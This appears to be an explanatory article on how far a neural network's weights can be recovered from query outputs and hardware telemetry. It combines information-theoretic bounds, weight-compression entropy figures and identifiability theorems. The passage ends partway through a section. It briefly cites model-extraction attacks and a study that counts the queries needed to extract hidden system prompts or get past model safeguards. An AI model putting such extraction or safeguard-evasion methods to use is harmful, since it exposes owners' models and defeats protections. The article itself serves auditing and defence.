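# How much of a large neural network's weights can be recovered from telemetry and query outputs

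## Weights, observations and what it means to recover a model

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Its output depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers set during training. The number of weights is written d. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a language model with d = 2.8 trillion. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) described it as the largest model whose weights anyone can download. The two models that then ranked above it, from Anthropic and OpenAI, are closed, so people outside those companies see only the models' outputs and, in some arrangements, telemetry from the machines running them.

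Suppose someone can query a model or read telemetry from the computers that run it, but cannot open the file of weights. How much of the file could they reconstruct? If very little, could they at least tell that it had been swapped for a different one?

Owners care whether their weights can be recovered because weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two motives for extracting a model, theft and reconnaissance, in which the copy is used to plan an attack on the original. Recovery also matters for secure inference, a family of methods for running a model on private data without exposing either the data or the model. These methods rely on the assumption that outputs do not reveal weights, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020).

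Auditors have nearly the opposite worry, that outputs reveal too little. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that a regulator may assess a model once and then assume that the provider keeps serving the same one, and users have no practical way to check. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) give examples of what can go undetected in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. In 2025 infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses, affected 16% of requests to one model at the peak, and went unnoticed for weeks. The same year, the chatbot Grok ran on X with altered system prompts, the instructions a model receives before the user's text, on three occasions. Neither account involves a change of weights, so a model's behaviour can change while its weights stay the same.

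### A classifier with 24 weights

A very small network might take eight measurements of a flower and pick one of three species. It has eight weights for each species, one per measurement, so it has 24 weights in total (d = 24). To score a species, it multiplies each measurement by the matching weight and adds up the products. In matrix notation the network is z = Wx, where x is the column of eight measurements, W is a grid of weights with three rows and eight columns, and z is the column of three scores. The last step of a language model is much the same, with a row for every token (a word or piece of a word) instead of every species. Many layers of hidden neurons come before that step. Their values are intermediate quantities that never leave the machine, and these layers hold most of the weights in a large model.

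The raw scores in z are logits. To turn them into probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, an operation called softmax. Logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The natural logarithms of those probabilities, called logprobs, are −0.42, −1.42 and −2.32. Each is the original logit minus the same number, 2.42. Logprobs therefore preserve the gaps between the logits but lose their overall level, which affects what an outsider can learn.

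Training arrives at the weights by many small corrections. In the usual method, stochastic gradient descent, each correction has the form

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

where θₜ is the full list of weights at step t, η sets the step size, and gₜ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss (a measure of error on the current batch of examples) rises fastest. The sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on is the weight trajectory. It continues if the owner goes on updating the model after release. A thousand steps take the flower classifier through 1,001 settings, or 24,024 numbers, and the finished classifier is just the last 24 of them.

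### What an outsider can see

Query output is what the network returns for an input the outsider chooses. The least informative kind is the label alone, here the name of the top-scoring species. Other interfaces return the label with its probability, the probabilities of the top few classes, all the probabilities, or the raw logits. Jagielski and colleagues set out these five levels in 2019, and Biswas, Ojha and colleagues use the same five in *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026). They note that one label from K classes carries at most log₂ K bits, which is about 1.58 bits for three species.

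Language models complicate this a little because they usually draw the next token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token (unless two are tied), and higher values spread the probability more evenly across tokens. Each sampled token is therefore a single random draw, whereas logprobs give the probabilities directly, as logarithms. Most interfaces do not return logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues found in 2025 that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models, returned them, and then only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Logprobs can also vary between identical requests. When they sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly over two weeks, the logprobs fluctuated around their averages. In general, other requests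 in the same batch and differences between machines slightly change the computed values.

Telemetry is a different sort of evidence, consisting of measurements that a system reports while it runs, whether or not anyone is querying the model. Training telemetry comes from the training software and might include the loss at each step or the overall size of the latest weight change. For the flower classifier, a loss reading gives one number for a step that changes 24 weights.

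Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected hardware telemetry by reading nine counters once a second from NVIDIA graphics processors: how busy the processor and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction. None of these counters records the weights. They consider this an advantage because a regulator could learn that a data centre is training a model without learning the model's weights.

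### Four things that "recovering a model" can mean

The most demanding goal is to recover the exact weights, every number in the owner's file. For many networks this is impossible from query outputs alone, however many queries the outsider makes, because the weights have symmetries, which are changes that leave every output the same. Jagielski and colleagues give the standard examples for networks with ReLU neurons, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. One is renumbering the hidden neurons. Another is multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number.

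The flower classifier has no hidden neurons, but it still has symmetries, which Biswas and colleagues describe for output layers in general. Adding the same eight numbers to each of the three rows of W changes all three logits by the same amount for any given flower, so the logprobs and the label stay the same. If the outsider sees only labels, doubling every weight is also a symmetry, because the same species still has the highest probability, although that probability rises from 0.66 to 0.86 in the example above.

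So the realistic version of the first goal is to recover the weights up to symmetry, meaning any weight setting that produces the same outputs as the original and is therefore just as useful to a thief.

Copying a model's behaviour is a weaker goal still, and how much weaker depends on what counts as a copy. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish agreement on every possible input, agreement on the inputs one cares about (fidelity), and competence at the same task (accuracy). The last two can require few queries. In one experiment, they copied a network that reads house numbers from photographs. They used its answers on only 250 images, and the copy matched its predictions on 96% of test images. However, they also used the target's whole training set of 73,257 images, without labels, and most of what the copy learned must have come from there. High agreement is therefore poor evidence that anyone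 has recovered weights.

Imitation also tends to fall short of perfect agreement with the target. On a set of clothing images, copies trained with the same starting weights and data order as the target still agreed with it on only 93.7% of test images. The remaining randomness came from the graphics processors' arithmetic.

The fourth goal is to determine whether the model has changed, which does not require knowing any of its weights. Chauvin and colleagues formalized this in 2026 as deciding whether θ₀ = θ₁, where θ₀ and θ₁ are the weights at a first and a later visit. Outputs cannot always settle that, because renumbering the hidden neurons changes the weights file but not the outputs. The 2025 work on logprobs instead defines the task as deciding whether the distribution of responses is the same for every prompt. Under this definition, renumbering does not count as a change, but a new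 system prompt or a faulty server does. This version is probably more useful to an auditor, though it does not identify what changed.

### Measuring what an observation tells

We can compare what an outsider receives with what the weights contain by measuring both in bits. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to specify an unknown, given what the observer already knows. It is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all possible values, where p is the probability of each value. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a roll of a fair six-sided die has an entropy of log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

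Now someone rolls the die out of sight and announces "even". Three faces remain possible, so the entropy falls to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, and the announcement has conveyed 1 bit. Mutual information is this reduction in entropy, averaged over everything the observer might have heard. Suppose instead that the announcer says only "six" or "not six". Hearing "six" identifies the face, but that happens one time in six, and the other five times the listener rules out only one face. The mutual information is about 0.65 bits, less than for "even" or "odd".

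Noise further reduces the information an observation carries. A report of a coin toss that is wrong 10% of the time carries 0.53 bits instead of 1. *Information Theory* (Ghahramani, 2000) gives this figure for the equivalent communication line. Fluctuating logprobs and rounded power readings lose information in the same way.

The data-processing inequality is the theorem that no analysis of an observation can add information about what produced it. Someone told only that a die roll was even has at most 1 bit of information about the roll, however much they compute. In symbols, if X gives rise to Y and an analyst works out Z from Y alone, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I is mutual information. For a network, X is the weights, Y is the whole record of queries and telemetry, and Z is the attempted reconstruction. *Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020) applies the same theorem to the related problem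 of traces of deleted training data. An attacker can recover no more information about the deleted data than the outputs contain, which is at most the amount in the weights.

Entropy depends on what the observer knows. As Ghahramani remarks, tomorrow's weather may be very uncertain to a layman and much less so to a meteorologist. The flower classifier's 24 weights, at 16 bits each, have an entropy of at most 384 bits, but it could be far lower for someone who knows the training data. Anything the analyst already knows, such as a leaked older version of the model, therefore has to be included before counting bits. The count also applies only to weights as a computer stores them, with finitely many possible values. Differential entropy, the corresponding quantity for idealised real numbers, does not count bits.

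If the observations carry too few bits to determine the weights, Fano's inequality sets a lower bound on the probability of guessing them wrong. But whether the weights have changed is a yes-or-no question, so its answer has at most 1 bit of entropy for any d.

### Identifiable and detectable

Weights are identifiable from a kind of observation if unlimited observations of that kind would determine them uniquely, apart from stated symmetries. For the flower classifier, identifiability depends heavily on the interface. The table assumes that the outsider can submit any eight numbers as measurements, as often as needed, that sampling is the only source of noise, and that the weights have no special coincidences among them.

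| What comes back | Independent numbers that unlimited queries fix | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 24 | Nothing |
| Logprobs | 16 | Eight numbers common to all three rows |
| A label drawn at random from the probabilities | 16 | The same eight |
| The top label | 15 | The same eight, and the overall scale |

With logits, eight suitably different flowers are enough, because each supplies three equations and there are 24 unknowns. With the random labels in the third row, an outsider can repeat the same query many times and tally the answers to estimate the probabilities, which the top label never discloses. Identifiability does not depend on how long that would take.

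A change is detectable if some test can tell it from no change with small error rates and a feasible number of observations. Chauvin and colleagues score a test by adding its rate of false alarms to its rate of missed changes, and they count the cost of the queries separately. A perfect test scores 0, and one that guesses without using the evidence scores 1.

Even with only 24 weights, an observation can reveal that the weights changed without determining what they are. Suppose the owner raises one weight by 0.01. With exact logits, repeating a single query after the change exposes it, provided the corresponding measurement is not zero, but three logits are far too few to determine 24 weights. With top labels, the outsider needs a flower so close to the border between two species that the change alters its label. Almost any flower picked at random would keep the same label.

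## An auditor's bit budget set against a billion or a trillion weights

Eight queries that return exact logits determine all 24 weights of the flower classifier. Large language models have billions or trillions of weights, and most outsiders see much less than logits. Suppose an auditor logs ten 32-bit readings a second for a year from the machines running such a model, and receives one token in reply to each of 1,000 test queries. The auditor knows the model's architecture and has unlimited time for the analysis. Could they work out the weights?

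A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so the telemetry comes to 10 × 32 × 31,536,000 bits, or about 1.0×10¹⁰. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most log₂ 128,000 bits, just under 17, so the answers add at most 17,000 bits, about as many as the telemetry delivers in 53 seconds.

Both figures measure the size of the record, which could hold far less information about the weights. A temperature reading takes up 32 bits even if it has nothing to do with the weights. The total must also include everything the auditor sees, including the timing of replies if their delays vary and the auditor measures them. To keep the sums simple, we assume that readings and replies arrive on a fixed schedule.

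### Choosing queries adaptively

Even if the auditor chooses each query after reading the earlier answers, they cannot extract more information about the weights than the combined size of the answers.

Write θ for the weights and Y₁, Y₂, …, Yₙ for the items the auditor receives, whether readings or answers. The chain rule for mutual information splits the information in the whole record into the amounts that each item adds to the ones before it:

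I(θ; Y₁, …, Yₙ) = I(θ; Y₁) + I(θ; Y₂ | Y₁) + … + I(θ; Yₙ | Y₁, …, Yₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". An item that is b bits long has at most 2^b possible values, so its entropy is at most b bits, and it cannot reduce anyone's uncertainty about θ by more than its own entropy. This holds whatever the auditor learned earlier and whatever query they chose. If the items are b₁, b₂, …, bₙ bits long, adding up the terms gives

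I(θ; Y₁, …, Yₙ) ≤ b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ = B

The queries add no information about θ beyond what the earlier items provide, because the auditor chooses each query using only those items and perhaps a private coin toss, which is independent of θ. A proof in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same step for labels that a learner requests adaptively. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) handles adaptive choices by including the queries in the record and applying the data-processing inequality to queries and answers together. Either way, the auditor's reconstruction contains at most B bits of information about the weights.

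Good queries still help because they use more of each answer's capacity. For someone trying to find a four-digit lock code, the answer to "Is it 0000?" carries about 0.0015 bits on average, while the answer to "Is it 5000 or higher?" carries one bit, the most a yes-or-no answer can carry on average.

### Two limits on guessing the weights

Suppose the weights have M possible settings, all equally likely. A record of B bits can take at most 2^B different forms, and the auditor's method produces one guess for each. Before any evidence arrives, we could therefore write out a list of every guess the auditor might end up making, and it would have at most 2^B entries. The final guess can be right only if the true setting is on the list, and the probability of that is at most

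2^B / M

Ten yes-or-no answers about the lock code, which has 10,000 possible values, lead to at most 1,024 different guesses, so the chance of naming the code correctly is at most 10.24%. Fourteen answers allow up to 16,384 guesses, more than the number of possible codes, so the bound no longer rules anything out. The argument works for any choice of queries and any amount of noise or computing power.

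*Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) measures leaks by how much an observation raises the chance of guessing a secret in one try. Observing B bits can multiply that chance by at most 2^B. This bound also holds when some settings are more likely than others, in which case the chance before the observation is the probability of the most likely setting.

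Fano's inequality starts from mutual information instead of the length of the record. Let pₑ be the probability that the guess is wrong, R the record, and h(pₑ) the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability pₑ. Then

h(pₑ) + pₑ log₂(M − 1) ≥ H(θ | R)

where H(θ | R) is the entropy that remains once the auditor has read the record. The proof in *Quantum information theory* splits this remaining uncertainty into two parts. It takes at most h(pₑ) bits to specify whether the guess is right. If the guess is wrong, it takes at most log₂(M − 1) more to specify which of the other settings is the true one. When all settings are equally likely, the remaining entropy is log₂ M minus the mutual information. Since h(pₑ) is never more than 1, the inequality then simplifies to

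pₑ ≥ 1 − (I(θ; R) + 1) / log₂ M

We can always put B in place of I(θ; R), at the cost of a weaker bound.

If the unknown is 100 bits long and the record is 50, Fano's inequality caps the auditor's chance of being right at about 51%, whereas the limit 2^B/M is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵. Fano's inequality is looser because it uses only the average amount of information. An observation that discloses all 100 bits half the time and nothing otherwise also carries 50 bits on average, and it would let the auditor succeed half the time. A 50-bit record cannot disclose all 100 bits that often.

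Fano's inequality is more useful than the bound 2^B/M when a log is long but mostly irrelevant to the weights. If someone could show that a year of readings contained only a million bits about the weights, an auditor could apply Fano's inequality with that million, whereas B in 2^B/M would still be ten billion.

### A billion weights and a trillion weights

A billion weights at 16 bits each hold at most 1.6×10¹⁰ bits, and the auditor's budget is 63% of that. If every setting of the weights is equally likely, the auditor has almost no chance of recovering them all exactly, because 5.9 billion bits are missing and each missing bit halves the chance of success. The shortfall is only 37%, though, so keeping the log for 19 months instead of 12 would have raised the budget to the size of the whole file. The bit count also doesn't rule out partial recovery. If the readings were copies of the weights,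 a year of them would include 630 million weights.

A trillion weights hold up to 1.6×10¹³ bits. The same year of telemetry provides 0.063% as many bits, and it would take nearly 1,600 years to collect the full number. The flower classifier's weights fill only 384 bits, which the telemetry matches in 1.2 seconds. The counting argument is therefore strong for the largest models, marginal at a billion weights and useless for very small networks.

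The interface matters as well as d. The auditor would need about 350 million more one-token answers to close the gap for the billion-weight model. If the interface returned all 128,000 logits as 32-bit numbers, each reply would be 4.1 million bits long, and about 1,400 replies would close the gap. Those replies still might not reveal the weights, because different replies can repeat much of the same information, so a bit count can only rule out records that are too small.

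In *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, Nagaraj (2026) presents the counting argument as a heuristic rather than a theorem and identifies two gaps in it. Entropy does not count bits when the weights are real numbers, and an auditor who cannot determine the weights exactly may still be able to detect a change in them.

### How many bits trained weights contain

Storing each weight in 16 bits only sets an upper limit on the information it can hold. The counting argument depends on the entropy of the weights, which may not grow in proportion to d.

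Engineers have gathered evidence on this while trying to fit large models into less memory without altering any weights. If a compressor can shrink weights to 11 bits each and restore them exactly, their entropy is at most about 11 bits each for anyone who knows the assumptions built into the compressor.

Many language models store their weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two that sets a weight's rough size) and seven for the mantissa (its finer digits). *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) found that the signs and mantissas are close to random but the exponents are highly predictable. Only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents appear, and the exponent's entropy is about 2.6 bits instead of 8. The paper's compressed format, DFloat11, gives common exponents short codes and rare ones long codes. It shrank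 Llama-3.1-405B from 812 gigabytes to 551, or 10.87 bits per weight. Across 15 models, the compressed size ranged from 10.87 to 11.49 bits per weight. *ZipServ* (2026) reports nearly the same exponent entropy, 2.57 to 2.74 bits, and found that the seven most common exponents cover more than 95% of the weights.

These savings come from inefficiency in the number format, not from any pattern the model learned. *LCT* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calculates that random numbers drawn from a bell curve and rounded to BF16 have an entropy of 10.46 bits. Trained weights therefore compress about as well as these random numbers, or slightly worse.

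Compression saves less when weights are already stored in fewer bits. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *To Compress or Not?*, compressed language models stored as 8-bit floating-point numbers and saved only 9.8% to 14.8%. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, was at the top of that range and still needed about 6.8 bits per weight. The paper also gives a theoretical limit of about 4.67 bits, but that figure allows just one bit for the mantissa, which is a coarser format than that of the compressed models.

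In *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the entropy of weights in more formats, using six models with between 1.5 and 405 billion weights. They calculated it from how often each stored value occurs in each layer. The entropy was 10 to 12 bits per weight for BF16, 4 to 5 for 8-bit integers, and only 0.6 to 1.0 for plain 4-bit integers, because a few values account for most of the 4-bit weights. Widely used formats that rescale the weights in small groups take up only 1.1 to 1.3 times their entropy.

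The pattern was consistent from the smallest model to the largest. So for an observer who knows only how often each value occurs, entropy seems to grow in proportion to d, at around 11 bits per BF16 weight.

At a billion weights, this modest correction shrinks the unknown to 1.1×10¹⁰ bits, so the auditor's budget equals 92% of it instead of 63%. If we treat the weights as independent draws with the measured frequencies, Fano's lower bound on the error rate falls from 37% to about 6%.

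A tally also treats each weight in isolation, so it misses anything the auditor could infer from other knowledge. *Sign Lock-In* (Sakai and Ichikawa, 2026) found that the signs of trained weights are nearly incompressible, at close to one full bit each. Yet most weights in a language model trained from scratch kept their random initial signs, so an auditor who knew the starting weights could predict most of the final signs. If one in ten had flipped, the remaining entropy would be about 0.47 bits per sign instead of 1. An auditor with the full training recipe might need very little additional information to recover the weights.

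An earlier version of the model can help even more. *ZipLLM* (2025) describes a method that compares a fine-tuned model with its base model bit by bit and stores only the differences, which are mostly zeros. The saving depends on how much the versions differ. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) applied a similar method to successive checkpoints of Amber, an open model with 6.74 billion weights. The differences compressed to 38% of their original size at best, which is still about 6 bits per weight.

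A single step of reinforcement learning changes far less. In *NeMo-DCR*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that only 0.6% to 1.2% of BF16 weights changed per step over the first five steps in six open-weight models. If 1% change, specifying which ones takes about 0.08 bits per weight in the model, and giving their new values takes at most another 0.16, for a total of at most about 0.24.

Most of the other weights also change, but by so little that rounding removes the difference. In one reinforcement learning run, *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that an update altered more than 99% of the 32-bit weights kept by the training software, but only 0.61% of the weights in the BF16 copy. The entropy of an update therefore depends heavily on which copy the auditor wants to know.

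The table compares the auditor's budget with the unknown in four of these cases.

| What the auditor already knows | Bits left per weight | Budget against a billion weights | Budget against a trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that each weight has 16 bits | 16 | 63% of the unknown | 0.063% |
| How often each BF16 value occurs | About 11 | 92% | 0.092% |
| How often each plain 4-bit integer occurs | 0.6 to 1.0 | 10 to 17 times the unknown | 1.0% to 1.7% |
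| Every BF16 weight one reinforcement learning step earlier | At most 0.24 | At least 42 times the unknown | At least 4.2% |

For a trillion weights, the budget falls well short in the first three cases and probably in the last, although 0.24 bits is only an upper limit. For a billion weights, the conclusion depends on the storage format and on what the auditor already knows. Where the budget exceeds the number of unknown bits, counting bits cannot show whether the weights can be recovered, because the bits collected may be unrelated to them. For example, temperature readings with no connection to an update would not help recover it, even if they contained 42 times as many bits as the update.

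### From bits to a number of queries

We can also turn Fano's inequality around and ask how many queries an outsider needs. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, do this for a hidden target with K equally likely values, where each reply carries I bits of information about the target. To be wrong no more than a fraction ε of the time, the outsider needs

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

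queries. Their derivation assumes that, for a given target, the replies are independent of one another. If we replace I with the maximum size of a reply, the chain-rule argument extends the bound to adaptive queries. With 17 bits per reply and ε = 0.001, identifying a trillion equally likely 16-bit weights from one-token answers alone would take at least 940 billion of them.

They tested the inverse relation between N and I on seven language models. They tried to recover a hidden system prompt, recover a text they had made the model unlearn, or get past the model's safeguards, but they did not try to recover weights. They varied what the interface disclosed, estimated I with a separate neural network, and counted the queries needed to succeed. With answer tokens alone, success took about a thousand queries. Adding logits cut this to about a hundred, and showing the model's reasoning cut it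 to a few dozen.

If N is inversely proportional to I, plotting log N against log I gives a line with a slope of −1. For methods that adapted to earlier replies, the average slope for each model was between −0.97 and −1.03. For methods that did not adapt, it was between −0.32 and 0.26, so extra leakage did little to reduce the number of queries. Kaneko and Baldwin write that none of the adaptive slopes differed significantly from −1, but their results include a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1, below the usual threshold of 0.05. One such value is unsurprising among more than a dozen regressions. The experiments are decent evidence that halving the leak roughly doubles the number of queries an adaptive outsider needs, at least for targets much smaller than a model's weights.

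Kaneko and Baldwin also give a simpler bound, which they state for targets of any kind:

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

This bound fails on an easy case. If the target is a fair coin toss and the model reports it without noise, each reply carries exactly 1 bit and a single query always gives the right answer. At ε = 0.001, however, the bound requires log₂ 1,000 queries, or about ten, and the requirement grows without limit as ε approaches zero. The longer bound holds in this case, but with K = 2 it gives a minimum of −0.001 queries, which rules nothing out.

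The proof goes wrong by dropping the target's entropy, which Fano's inequality includes. It concludes that learning any target requires at least log₂(1/ε) bits of information. For ε = 1/1024, that would mean ten bits to learn the result of one coin toss, which has at most one bit of entropy.

The formula does not give a strict minimum for noisy replies either. If each reply is wrong 10% of the time, it carries 0.53 bits and the formula requires 19 replies. But the majority verdict of nine independent replies is wrong only 0.089% of the time, which meets the target of 0.1%. The formula does scale correctly for noisy replies, since the number needed grows in proportion to log(1/ε). The error can't be detected from the fitted slopes, because any other constant in place of log₂(1/ε) would also produce a slope of −1.

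The simpler bound does follow from the longer one when K is large, which at ε = 0.001 means the target has more than about 2,000 possible values. But it is far too weak to be useful for weights. With 17 bits per reply, it shows only that identifying a trillion weights takes at least one query, while the longer bound gives a minimum of 940 billion.

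## Why entropy misleads when weights are real numbers

The bit counts so far rely on each weight having finitely many possible values. Much of the theory of neural networks instead treats weights as real numbers, which can take infinitely many values. A few small calculations show that differential entropy, the version of entropy for real numbers, cannot be meaningfully compared with the number of bits an auditor has received. The weights are therefore not necessarily safe when the differential entropy is the larger number.

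### Entropy that depends on the units

Suppose a weight x has probability density p(x), so that the chance of finding it in a narrow interval is p(x) times the interval's width. Its differential entropy is

h(x) = −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx

This is the ordinary entropy formula with an integral in place of the sum. If the weight is equally likely to lie anywhere in an interval of length a, the density is 1/a and h = log₂ a. An interval of length 8 gives 3 bits, and an interval of length 1 gives zero, even though the weight is still unknown. An interval of length 1/2 gives −1 bit, so h cannot be the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the weight.

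Differential entropy also changes with the scale of the weights. Multiplying a weight by a positive number c adds log₂ c bits to its differential entropy. If the owner of a billion-weight model multiplies every weight by 1,000, each weight's differential entropy rises by log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits. The total rises by about 10¹⁰ bits, as much as the auditor's whole year of telemetry. But the weights are no harder to recover, because anyone who knows the factor can divide by it.

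Claude Shannon warned of this when he introduced the quantity in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). He wrote that in the continuous case the measurement is "relative to the coordinate system" (quoted in Ellerman, 2020, *Extending Shannon entropy to continuous variables*).

Rescaling a ReLU neuron, a symmetry of ReLU networks, has a similar effect. Suppose a neuron has eight incoming weights, a bias and three outgoing weights. If the owner multiplies the incoming weights and the bias by 1,024 and divides the outgoing weights by 1,024, the differential entropy rises by 10 bits for each of the nine multiplied numbers and falls by 10 bits for each of the three divided ones. The total rises by 60 bits, although the network still computes the same function.

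### When information exceeds entropy

If the weights θ can take only finitely many values, an observation R cannot carry more information about them than their entropy H(θ), because I(θ; R) = H(θ) − H(θ | R) and H(θ | R) is never negative. For real-valued weights, the same formula holds with differential entropy h in place of H. But h(θ | R) can be negative, so h(θ) is not an upper bound on the information R carries about the weights.

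A weight distributed uniformly on an interval of length 1/2 has a differential entropy of h = −1 bit. Learning which half of the interval contains the weight leaves an interval of length 1/4, whose differential entropy is −2 bits. The information gained is therefore −1 − (−2) = 1 bit, as expected for a choice between two equal halves, and it exceeds the weight's differential entropy.

If the report gives the weight's exact value, the remaining interval shrinks to a point and its differential entropy falls to minus infinity, so the report provides infinite information. The same is true of any exact output that determines the weight.

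*GILBO* (Alemi and Fischer, 2018) gives three examples of how much information can be carried about a random number between −1 and 1. The number's sign carries 1 bit, a noiseless reversible function of the number carries infinitely many, and a copy rounded to 32-bit floating point carries 26. Of those 26 bits, one is for the sign, 23 are for the finer digits and only two are for the exponent. The exponent adds so few because it is fairly predictable, since half of such numbers are larger than 1/2 in size, another quarter are between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on.

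Mutual information does not depend on the units, as Alemi and Fischer point out, so it still makes sense for real-valued weights. However, differential entropy is not a valid upper limit on it.

### Solving the 24-weight classifier

The flower classifier shows what infinite information can and cannot do. Suppose the interface returns exact logprobs. Call the three rows of weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, and the three logprobs ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃. Subtracting one logprob from another gives the gap between the two logits:

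ℓ₁ − ℓ₃ = (w₁ − w₃) · x

ℓ₂ − ℓ₃ = (w₂ − w₃) · x

Here x is the list of eight measurements, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The simplest query is a flower whose first measurement is 1 and whose others are all 0. If the logprobs for species 1, 2 and 3 are −0.42, −1.42 and −2.32, then the first weight for species 1 is 1.90 higher than species 3's, and the first weight for species 2 is 0.90 higher than species 3's. Seven more queries of this kind give the differences for the other measurements.

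Any eight flowers will do if no flower's measurements are a weighted sum of the others'. The outsider puts the measurements in the columns of an 8 × 8 matrix X, writes the eight values of ℓ₁ − ℓ₃ as a row, and multiplies that row by the inverse of X to get w₁ − w₃. The same calculation with ℓ₂ − ℓ₃ gives w₂ − w₃.

That makes 16 numbers, two from each reply. Each reply contains three logprobs, but the probabilities must sum to 1, so two of them determine the third. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) make the same deduction in *Information Bottleneck* when they count the possible states of a softmax layer.

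The other eight numbers are the entries of w₃, which no query reveals. In the example above, first weights of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for the three species would give the same replies as 102.0, 101.0 and 100.1. If the weights are a point in 24-dimensional space, the replies fix its position in only 16 directions.

So eight exact replies carry infinitely many bits about the weights but still leave a third of the directions unknown. Infinite information does not guarantee that someone can recover the weights, and negative differential entropy does not rule out recovery.

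### How many exact answers fix a network

The classifier is easy to solve because the differences between its logprobs are linear in the weights. Deeper networks are not linear in their weights, but many can still be solved from a modest number of exact answers. Sontag's *For differential equations with r parameters, 2r+1 experiments are enough for identification* gives the general result in its title.

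Sontag had cell biology in mind, and one example is a model of how a cell makes an enzyme. It has five unknowns: the starting amounts of the enzyme and its messenger RNA, and three constants. Measuring the RNA at 11 randomly chosen moments is enough to tell apart any two settings of the unknowns that would ever produce different RNA levels. Some settings can't be told apart this way because they all keep the RNA level at exactly 1. If the experimenter can also add a chosen amount of a substance that neutralizes the enzyme, every pair of settings becomes distinguishable, so 11 random experiments determine all five unknowns.

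The proof counts dimensions. A pair of settings consists of 2r numbers. A query fails to distinguish the two settings only if their outputs are equal, which is one equation. Each random query therefore lowers the dimension of the set of undistinguished pairs by at least one. After 2r queries, isolated pairs may remain, and one more random query removes them. Sontag constructs systems for which no choice of 2r queries is enough, so the general bound of 2r + 1 cannot be lowered.

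The theorem has three important conditions:

- The output must be a real-analytic function of the parameters and the query, which means that a convergent power series describes it near every point. Two different analytic functions cannot agree throughout a region, so a random query almost never lands where they agree. The theorem fails for functions that are merely smooth.
- The measurements must be exact.
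- It only separates settings that some experiment can separate. For the flower classifier, 2r + 1 is 49, and 49 flowers leave the same eight numbers unknown as eight flowers do.

Networks built from tanh, sigmoid or softmax functions are analytic. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any analytic network with q weights, the outputs at almost every choice of 2q + 1 inputs determine the whole function. This includes transformers if all their components are analytic. ReLU networks are not analytic because ReLU has a sharp corner at zero. For any finite list of inputs between 0 and 1, the paper constructs two different ReLU networks, each with three hidden neurons, that give the same output for every input on the list. Each network outputs zero except for a narrow spike, which fits in a gap between the inputs.

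The function a tanh network computes nearly determines its weights, which is not true of every network. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (Fefferman and Markel) outlines a theorem that the outputs for all inputs determine the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, and all the weights and biases. The only ambiguity comes from renumbering hidden neurons and from reversing the sign of everything that goes into and out of one. *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (Fefferman, 1994) gives the full proof.

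The method extends the output function from real inputs to complex ones. At complex inputs, tanh has poles, points where it becomes infinite, evenly spaced along a line. A first-layer neuron's weight determines the spacing of its poles, and its bias determines where they start. Infinitely many poles of a second-layer neuron crowd around each first-layer pole, and a third layer adds another level of crowding. The number of levels gives the network's depth, and the pattern around each point gives the number of neurons and their weights.

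Fefferman and Markel assume, among other things, that no weight or bias is zero. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) notes that practitioners would no longer consider such a network typical, and it settles the tanh case under weaker conditions. Both results use the network's outputs at every input, but Grohs and Trödler (2026) show in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks* that finitely many inputs are enough. For a tanh network with P weights and biases, the outputs at almost any 2P + 1 inputs determine every weight and bias, up to the same renumbering and sign changes. This holds if each hidden neuron has some nonzero incoming and outgoing weights, and no two neurons in a layer have the same incoming weights and bias, or exactly opposite ones.

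The outsider needs fewer queries if they also see the values of the hidden neurons. Sarangi and colleagues show that for almost all networks with a suitable activation function, such as tanh, the number of queries then only has to exceed the width of the widest layer. Because the outsider knows each layer's inputs and outputs, they can solve for its weights much as in the flower classifier.

### What rounding takes away

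These theorems set no limit on how much an outsider can learn from one reply, because an exact real number has infinitely many digits. This is why they seem to contradict the counting argument.

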